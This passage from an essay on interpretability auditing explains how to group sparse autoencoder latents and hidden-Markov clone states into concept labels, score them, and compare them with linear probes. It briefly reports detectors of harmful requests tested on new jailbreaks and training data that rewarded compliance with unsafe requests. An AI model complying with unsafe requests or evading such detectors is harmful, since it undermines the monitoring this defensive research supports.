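| Rule | "Starts with S" and "short" | Two clones of one corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Same future | Separate in ordinary text, together if only the first letter comes next | Separate if the places beyond ever differ in what the agent observes |
| Same effect | Together for the first letter, separate for the meaning | Together for the wall colour, separate for the destination |
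| Shorter description | Separate, unless losing a rare word costs too little | Separate if the agent visits them often enough |
| Agreement between people | Separate if labels may overlap | Together from one view, separate if the route is visible |

In ordinary text, "short" and "Sunday" lead to different next words, so the predictive rule separates them. The rule would also break up the "starts with S" latent, because the words it fires on have little in common apart from their spelling, and no predictive state would have that label. In a prompt for a word's first letter, the same text comes next for all these words, so the rule would group them together.

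The causal rule also depends on the outcome. Chanin and colleagues found that the two latents add similar amounts of the "starts with S" direction when they fire. Switching on either one should therefore push the model towards answering S, so an auditor studying spelling can treat them as one. If the outcome is the next word in a story, the latent for "short" also contributes the word's identity, so it needs a separate label.

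The description-length rule is less decisive. Suppose 2% of tokens start with S and one token in 10,000 is "short", and treat the latents again as on or off:

| Arrangement | Bits per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Both latents fire on "short" | 142.91 |
| Only the "short" latent fires on "short" | 142.35 |
| "Short" is a special case that the sender specifies only after "starts with S" | 142.35 |
| No latent for "short" | 141.44 |

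The rule ranks absorption above two latents that fire together, and it barely distinguishes absorption from a hierarchy. Dropping the latent for "short" gives the shortest description, although that description no longer identifies the word. A limit on average error might not prevent this, because the error would occur on only one token in 10,000. The rule therefore offers little protection against missing rare cases.

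People can easily tell whether a word is short and whether it starts with S, so annotators who answer the two questions separately should agree almost perfectly on both. If they must choose a single label for each word, as with the senses in OntoNotes, they will have trouble with the word "short" because both labels are correct. The level selected by a rule based on annotator agreement therefore depends partly on whether the labels may overlap.

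The rules differ mainly in which differences between the corridors matter. If one corridor leads to a kitchen and the other to a lift, the predictive rule keeps the clones separate. If both lead to rooms that look identical and stay that way whatever the agent does, the rule merges them, even though the building has two corridors. A person who saw only photographs of the grey walls would also merge them, but a person with a floor plan would keep them separate.

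Counting the bits needed to describe the agent's observations shows how much data would justify keeping the clones separate. If the kitchen and the lift are equally likely to come next, merging the clones adds one bit per visit, because the state no longer determines which one follows. If the second clone takes 200 bits to describe, keeping it shortens the total description only after more than 200 visits. A dangerous but rarely visited corridor could easily have fewer visits than that.

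The auditor should choose the rule that fits her question. The causal rule is the best basis for a claim about behaviour, if she can name the outcome and intervene on it. The predictive rule is the natural choice for clones, which are built to predict. Description length can help compare dictionaries but is a poor guide to rare concepts. Agreement between people works best as an additional requirement, since a label that annotators can't apply is of little use under any other rule.

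### Keeping several levels in a tree

The auditor could also use labels at several levels, arranged in a tree. The tree might have "starts with S" at the top, "short" and the other S words below it, and particular uses of "short" below that. A search for S words would include everything under the top label, so it would find "short" even if the general latent does not activate on it. A search for "short" alone could use the label for that word. If a retrained SAE splits a latent, the new latents can go under the old label.

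Ayonrinde and colleagues give a theoretical argument for trees. In a flat dictionary without overlap, "bird" and "other animal" have separate latents. In a tree, the sender first specifies whether an animal is present and specifies "bird" only if there is one. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of inputs with an animal and with a bird, the costs are

$$\text{flat: } H(p_A - p_B) + H(p_B)$$

$$\text{tree: } H(p_A) + p_A\,H(p_B / p_A)$$

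where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a latent that is on with probability $p$. The tree never takes more bits, but the saving can be small. With animals on 10% of inputs and birds on 4%, the tree takes 0.566 bits per input and the flat dictionary 0.570. With animals on half the inputs and birds on a fifth, it is 1.49 against 1.60. For rare concepts, the main advantage of a tree is therefore convenience for the auditor, not compression.

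In a tree, each label can also be understood on its own. Ayonrinde and colleagues require the explanation of several active latents to be roughly the sum of their individual explanations. This still holds for each branch of a tree, because every label has only one path to the top.

That single path is also the main weakness, because any two labels in a tree must either be nested or have no cases in common. "Dog" and "Labrador" fit this, but "blue" and "square" don't, since they overlap but neither contains the other. Shalizi and Moore call two divisions incomparable when neither is a refinement of the other. If colour is at the top of the tree, "square" has to appear once under each colour, and an auditor who wants all squares has to collect them from every branch. If shape is at the top instead, "blue" has to be repeated under each shape.

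This quickly gets worse with more attributes. For four attributes with ten values each, a tree that splits on one attribute at a time has 11,110 labels instead of 40, and each value of the last attribute appears in 1,000 places. Discrete states have the same problem. In George and colleagues' simulated track, the 48 clones can form 4 groups by lap or 12 by position, and neither grouping subdivides the other. A tree that starts with laps would repeat "position 5" in all four branches.

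One solution is to let a label have several parents, so that "blue square" belongs under both "blue" and "square". This matches the concepts better, but each label no longer has a single path, so the branches are no longer separate. A simpler solution is to keep several shallow trees, one for each attribute, and give a state a label from every tree that applies. The latent for "short" could then have one label for its spelling, one for its part of speech and one for its meaning. The same input would count under several labels, so the auditor couldn't add up the cases across labels without counting some twice.

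## Combining labelled states in an audit

An auditor who wants to find every case of a concept usually needs more than one latent. She has to choose a label group, the set of states she treats together under one label, and a scoring rule that turns their activations into one answer for each input.

### Choosing the members

One approach starts from a good latent and adds others with similar decoder directions. This works for split siblings that add nearly the same thing to the reconstruction, but it tends to miss absorbing latents. In Gemma Scope, the "starts with S" latent has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the probe for S words, while the latent for "short" has a similarity of 0.12 with the same probe. If the two latents share nothing except the probe's direction, their cosine similarity is 0.6 × 0.12, or about 0.07. Random pairs of directions in this model typically have a similarity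 of about 0.02, so 0.07 is above chance but too low to pass any sensible threshold.

Co-activation is another basis for grouping. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use it to audit the data that developers use to train a model's behaviour. They treat each latent as on or off for each text sample and measure how much one latent's state reveals about another's:

$$\frac{H_g + H_h - H_{gh}}{\sqrt{H_g H_h}}$$

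Here $H_g$ and $H_h$ are the entropies of latents $g$ and $h$, and $H_{gh}$ is their joint entropy. The measure is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they always fire together. The method links the top 1% of pairs, then uses an algorithm to find communities with many links within them and few between them. Dropping communities of fewer than four latents left 814 clusters in an SAE with about 65,000 latents.

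The measure depends heavily on the length of the samples. If two latents each fire on 1% of tokens, it is 0.32 when half of each latent's firings coincide with the other's, and 0.002 when none do. A general latent and the latent that absorbs its cases therefore look unrelated when compared token by token. Over a whole document, the latents for lowercase and uppercase L would often both fire, but so would latents for "judge" and "defendant". Groups based on long samples are therefore closer to topics than to single concepts, which suits Bhalla and colleagues' aim of finding broad behaviours.

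An auditor can also select latents by their labels. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the latents whose labels resemble a key phrase and clusters documents by which of those latents fire. Using latents related to reasoning, this method grouped 1,000 solutions to school maths problems by how they were written. *ConceptViz* (2025) describes a visual tool that sorts latents by meaning into 10, 30 or 90 clusters. With 16,384 latents, even 90 clusters would average 182 latents each, so the clusters are more useful for finding candidates than for defining a group.

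Selecting latents by label misses anything the labels omit. A search for labels like "starts with S" would not return the latent labelled "short". A language model given all the labels might include "short" because the word starts with S, but the same rule would include the latent for every other S word, whether or not that latent encodes the first letter.

### Supernodes

Researchers also group latents when they trace how a model produces one answer. An attribution graph shows which latents, across the model's layers, influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. A graph can have hundreds of latents, so researchers often manually merge those with similar roles into supernodes. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin", one supernode might contain every latent related to Texas.

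Grouping latents by hand takes too long for large numbers of graphs. Cao, Do and Thai (2026) automate it in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*. They represent each latent by the tokens on which it fires most strongly, weighted by activation, and describe each token by the model's activations at all layers. The distance between two latents is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one weighted set of points into the other. They then use a clustering algorithm to look for supernodes whose latents are close together.

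On the Dallas prompt, this produced supernodes similar to a published set made by hand. Cao and colleagues also report that their distance matched latents across layers more accurately than decoder directions or a language model did. But the distance uses only the strongest firings, so it can miss what a latent does when it fires weakly.

The distances also come from a whole body of text, so they are the same for every prompt. In a spelling task, the latent for "short" belongs with other latents that carry the letter S, while in a story it belongs with latents for size. A person can put it in a different supernode for each prompt, but the automatic method can't adjust for this change of role. It also puts each latent in only one supernode per graph.

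### Selecting members with labelled cases

If the auditor has labelled cases, she can choose latents that complement each other. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, do this for image models:

1. List all the cases of the concept as uncovered.
2. Add the latent that best matches the uncovered cases, using a score that favours precision over recall.
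3. Remove the cases on which this latent fires from the list.
4. Repeat until another latent no longer raises the F1 of the whole group, or until the group reaches its maximum size.

The group counts as active when any member fires. Under this rule, it makes sense to favour precision, because adding a member can catch missed cases but can't remove false alarms from earlier members.

The stopping condition in step 4 is more generous than it may look. If a group catches $T$ of $P$ cases and fires on $N$ inputs in total, then

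$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{P + N}$$

A new latent that adds $t$ cases and $u$ false alarms raises this score whenever

$$\frac{t}{t+u} > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

When a group of latents has an F1 of 0.9, adding another latent raises the F1 if more than 45% of its additional firings are correct, even if it adds very few cases.

Klotz and colleagues found that groups of up to three latents matched labelled attributes in bird photographs better than the best single latents, but still scored well below a linear probe. Larger untrained SAEs also got higher matching scores, because a larger dictionary has more latents that match by chance. They therefore subtract the untrained SAE's score from the trained SAE's score.

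A further test of the groups used pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a solid or spotted breast. The group for the removed attribute should switch off and the group for the added one should switch on. For Top-K SAEs on the bird images, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 latents, but performance on the edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. A group can therefore match the labels by responding to things that tend to accompany the attribute.

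### An invented example

Suppose an auditor wants to find names of medicines, and she has 1,000 true cases. The numbers here are invented. The main latent catches 700, and a split sibling that fires on brand names catches 150 more. Forty latents for individual drugs catch another 100, and the remaining 50 activate none of these latents.

| Group | Cases caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
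|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main latent and sibling | 850 | 50 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| The same plus forty specific latents | 950 | 110 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Using the forty latents removes two thirds of the misses, but the auditor has to read 160 more inputs, 60 of which are false alarms. This is worthwhile if missing a case is worse than reading a few irrelevant texts.

The splitting test described earlier would miss these latents, because adding all forty raises F1 only from 0.895 to 0.922. The rule that Klotz and colleagues use would accept a typical latent, which adds 2.5 cases and 1.5 false alarms, but a maximum group size of three would exclude most of the forty.

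A latent that catches only two or three cases can look useful by chance. The auditor should therefore choose which latents to combine using one set of cases and measure the group's recall on another.

Precision depends on how common the concept is. If the auditor runs the same groups on text with a tenth as many medicines but about as much other text, the larger group catches 95 cases and still raises about 110 false alarms. Its precision falls to 0.46, compared with 0.63 for the smaller group.

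### Scoring the group

"Any member fires" is only one possible scoring rule. To score how strongly a prompt expresses a cluster, Bhalla and colleagues first measure each latent on the prompt, either by its largest activation or by the share of tokens on which it fires. If $v_1, \ldots, v_n$ are these values for a cluster of $n$ latents, they allow two scores:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\#\{j : v_j > 0\}}{n} \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{v_1 + \cdots + v_n}{n}$$

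The first is the share of members that fire anywhere in the prompt, and the second is the members' average value.

An invented group of 42 latents for words that start with S shows how the rules differ. On "Sunday", only the main latent fires, with an activation of 1. On "short", only the latent for that word fires, with an activation of 5. This 5-to-1 ratio is close to the one Chanin and colleagues found.

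| Rule | "Sunday" | "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Any member fires | 1 | 1 |
| Largest activation | 1 | 5 |
| Sum of activations | 1 | 5 |
| Share of members that fire | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Mean activation | 0.024 | 0.12 |

Both words start with S, so a good score should treat them alike. The largest activation and the sum treat them differently because latents have different scales. Dividing each latent's activation by its typical strength would correct this. The share of members that fire treats the words alike but is close to zero for both, since most of the members are alternatives that almost never fire together.

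A low share of active members is informative when the members tend to fire together. One of Bhalla and colleagues' clusters covers Judaism and Christianity, including scripture, doctrine and worship. A sermon might activate half of its latents, while a passing mention of a church might activate only one, so the share separates a text about religion from one that mentions it. The right rule therefore depends on how the auditor formed the group. Counting the group as active when any member fires suits split siblings and absorbing latents, while taking an average suits clusters based on co-activation.

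Bhalla and colleagues use a stricter average to compare two responses to the same prompt, one that raters or a model chose and one that they rejected. A latent counts as present in a response if it fires on more than 1% of the tokens. It scores +1 if it is present only in the chosen response, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The cluster's score is the average of its latents' scores.

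They prefer this to summing firing rates because large clusters and very frequent latents would dominate a sum, and stray firings would add noise. These reasons make sense for finding general trends, but the threshold can hide rare events. A latent that fires once in a 200-token response doesn't count, though it would in a 50-token response, and that one token could be the one that matters for safety.

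One test of the scores used Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 response pairs, to predict which clusters would become more active after a model trained on it. Compared with the measured changes, predictions for the responses as a whole had an $R^2$ of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit, and predictions for particular kinds of prompt had an $R^2$ of 0.58. The clusters also showed that some of the data rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model's score on a safety test fell after training.

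This is better evidence than a description score, because the groups predicted something the researchers measured later. It supports the groups more than their labels, though. The labels help people browse the data, but the statistical tests don't use them.

### Adding contributions along a probe direction

Another way to put latents on the same scale is to measure how much each one adds in the direction of the concept. Let $d_p$ be the direction of a probe for the concept, with length 1, and $G$ the label group. The score is

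$$s(x) = \sum_{l \in G} f_l(x)\,(w_l \cdot d_p)$$

where $f_l(x)$ is the activation of latent $l$ and $w_l$ is its decoder direction, also of length 1. With the activations from the last table, the main S latent contributes 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 on "Sunday", and the latent for "short" contributes 5 × 0.12 = 0.6 on that word. A threshold of 0.3 catches both. This extends the comparison that Chanin and colleagues made for "short" to a whole group.

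The sum also handles partial absorption. In the toy model where parent and child each had strength 1, the parent latent fired at 0.22 and the child latent at 1.27. If the reconstruction is accurate, the child latent must supply the missing 0.78 along the parent's direction, so the two contributions add up to the parent's full strength of 1.

The obvious objection is that an auditor who already has a probe doesn't need the latents. If the sum includes every latent in the dictionary, then

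$$x \cdot d_p = b_{\text{dec}} \cdot d_p + \sum_{l} f_l(x)\,(w_l \cdot d_p) + (x - \hat{x}) \cdot d_p$$

Apart from a constant, the left side is the probe's reading. The sum over latents leaves out the part of that reading that comes from the reconstruction error, and restricting the sum to a group leaves out more. The objection is right for detecting S words, since the probe did better than the best single latent in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested.

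But the sum shows which latents the probe's reading comes from. A probe gives one number for "short", while the separate terms show that nearly all of it comes from the latent for that word. The auditor can also use these terms to find latents missing from the group. She takes the cases that the probe detects and the group misses, ranks the active latents by their contribution, and considers adding the top ones. She should confirm some of them by ablation, because a latent can have a component along $d_p$ that the model doesn't use.

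### Latents compared with probes

Several studies have tested whether latents can compete with probes as detectors. They mostly report the AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

The broadest test is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. For each dataset, they trained a small probe on the 16 or 128 latents of a Gemma-2-9B SAE whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods that used the model's activations directly.

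They asked whether someone who already had the five methods would gain from adding the SAE probes. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and measured its AUC on new data. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and the average AUC fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also gave no meaningful gain with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

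SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of datasets when both used the last token of a text. The figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each latent's largest activation anywhere in the text, but fell to 8.7% once the ordinary methods could also combine information from several tokens. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from limiting the ordinary methods to the last token.

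The SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French, where it did not fire on the phrase at all. An auditor who tested this latent only in English would miss the failure, and its automatic label, "mentions of living rooms", gives no indication of it.

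Kantamneni and colleagues also had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. For a third task, they describe a change of 0.077 as an increase but conclude that the task needs all eight latents, which makes sense only if the AUC fell. Removing latents with irrelevant labels can help, but the gains are much smaller than the loss from switching from English to French.

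In a 2025 study of harmful requests, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected latents to do better than a probe on unfamiliar data, because they thought a few meaningful latents would pick up fewer accidental patterns than a probe with thousands of weights. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including new jailbreaks (phrasings meant to get around a model's refusals) and harmless tasks such as finding synonyms for words in a harmful text.

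The linear probe reached an AUC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training data well. Groups of about 20 latents fit the training data well and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. No choice of latents could recover the information left in the reconstruction error. Smith and colleagues also suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly, but their results don't show which explanation is right.

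Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues that such tests may underestimate SAEs because they mostly use clear tasks, good labels and similar training and test data. That's a fair criticism of some tests, but both of these studies included test data that differed from the training data, and the latents tended to do worse on it.

Newer work also finds that latents are better than other unlabelled units, which is an easier test. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), which studies predictions about clinical trials, SAE latents detected 58 attributes from expert annotations with an F1 above 0.5. Neurons detected 5, and an untrained random dictionary of the same size as the SAE detected 19, which shows how many matches a large dictionary can produce without training. These results don't show how the SAE would compare with a probe for each attribute.

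Latents have an advantage when the labels are bad. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text matched the vote more often than a probe trained on the faulty labels did, which makes sense because the latent was not trained on them. Over the whole test set, the two had about the same accuracy.

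Latents can also expose flaws in the data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks was separating their harmless prompts from the harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the data before training the final probes, so the probes benefited from the SAE too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by looking at the texts that activated an ordinary probe most, so an SAE isn't necessary for this.

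An auditor who has a clear concept and good examples of it should use a probe to detect it. A label group is more useful when she doesn't yet know what to look for, when she doubts her labels, or when she needs to know what the probe is responding to.

### Adding posterior probabilities

Discrete states are easier to combine than SAE features, because a hidden Markov model is in exactly one state at a time. The probability that it is in one of a group of states is therefore the sum of their posterior probabilities. SAE activations cannot be interpreted as probabilities in this way.

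Suppose an agent has moved through a building but can't yet tell where it is. The model gives one corridor clone a probability of 0.30 and another 0.35, and divides the rest among other places. An auditor who requires a single state to pass 0.5 would find no label, but if she adds the two clones' probabilities, she gets 0.65 for "corridor". She can find the probability that a rat is on its third lap in the same way, by adding the posteriors of the 12 clones for that lap.

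The sum can hide a difference that matters for what happens next. If the first clone leads to food with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, the merged label predicts food with probability

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.9 + 0.35 \times 0.1}{0.65} = 0.47$$

Neither corridor has a chance of food near 0.47. The prediction also depends on how the probability is divided between the two corridors. With posteriors of 0.60 and 0.05, "corridor" still has a probability of 0.65, but the predicted chance of food is 0.84.

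A grouping avoids this problem if it satisfies strong lumpability. Let $P(k \mid i)$ be the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $k$. The grouping is strongly lumpable if, for every two states $i$ and $j$ in the same group and for every group $B$,

$$\sum_{k \in B} P(k \mid i) = \sum_{k \in B} P(k \mid j)$$

All members of a group must have the same chance of moving to each group. The groups then form a Markov chain, so the auditor can predict the next group without knowing which member is active. If the agent can choose actions, the condition must hold for each action. The corridor clones do not meet this condition because their chances of reaching food are 0.9 and 0.1.

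Useful clones usually violate strong lumpability because they carry information about the next observation that the current one lacks. If an auditor could group all clones by what the agent observes and the grouping were strongly lumpable, the current observation would be enough to predict the next one, and a model with one state per observation would do just as well. So if clones improve the predictions, at least one group must violate the condition. Surplus clones with identical futures can satisfy it, so merging them is safe.

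The auditor has to check the whole grouping, not just one pair of states. In the nine-symbol sequences of Dedieu and colleagues, the two clones of the symbol 7 pass when checked as a pair, but the clones of the last filler symbol fail because they lead to different endings.

An auditor can therefore use a merged label to answer questions about where the agent is now, but should keep the posteriors of the individual clones for questions about what it will do or find next.

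### What to put in the audit report

A statement such as "the model represents names of medicines" doesn't give a reader enough to check it. For the invented group of 42 latents, a fuller entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label and level | Names of medicines, with brand names and individual drugs under one label |
| Members | 42 latents, listed by number, with the SAE they belong to and the method of selection |
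| Scoring rule | Any member fires |
| Recall | 0.95 on 1,000 cases from a pharmacy's product list |
| Precision | 0.90, with 1,000 true cases in the sample |
| Unexplained | 50 missed names, and anything in the SAE's reconstruction error |

The audit has to state the level of granularity because the same latents could support a different claim. If the question were about aspirin, most of the 42 latents would be irrelevant. Listing the latents lets others repeat the test and shows that the result applies to one SAE.

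The cases used to measure recall should come from outside the group, as with the earlier list of S words. If the auditor had collected her cases by reading texts on which the group fires, the sample would have left out the 50 names the group missed, and recall would have been 950 out of 950. A product list doesn't depend on the SAE, but it can leave out slang, misspellings and other languages, so the entry should record where the cases came from.

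The precision of a recall estimate also depends on the number of cases. A measured recall of 0.95 has a margin of error of about 0.04 with 100 cases and about 0.014 with 1,000. Even if a group catches all 100 cases, its true miss rate could be as high as 3%.

The unexplained part should include whatever the method filtered out. Bhalla and colleagues' SAE, for example, explained 83% of the variance in the model's activations on Dolci, compared with 86% on the chat data used to train it. The remaining 17% belongs to no latent, and therefore to no label group. The researchers also set aside the 5% of response pairs with the least activity in their clusters, and their viewer hides clusters of fewer than ten latents by default. These filters are reasonable for finding broad trends, but the default view would hide a concept with only two latents, such as the lowercase and uppercase L.

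An auditor can't treat an inactive group of labelled states as proof that a concept is absent. If a million texts contain 10,000 names of medicines, a group with a recall of 0.95 misses about 500 of them.
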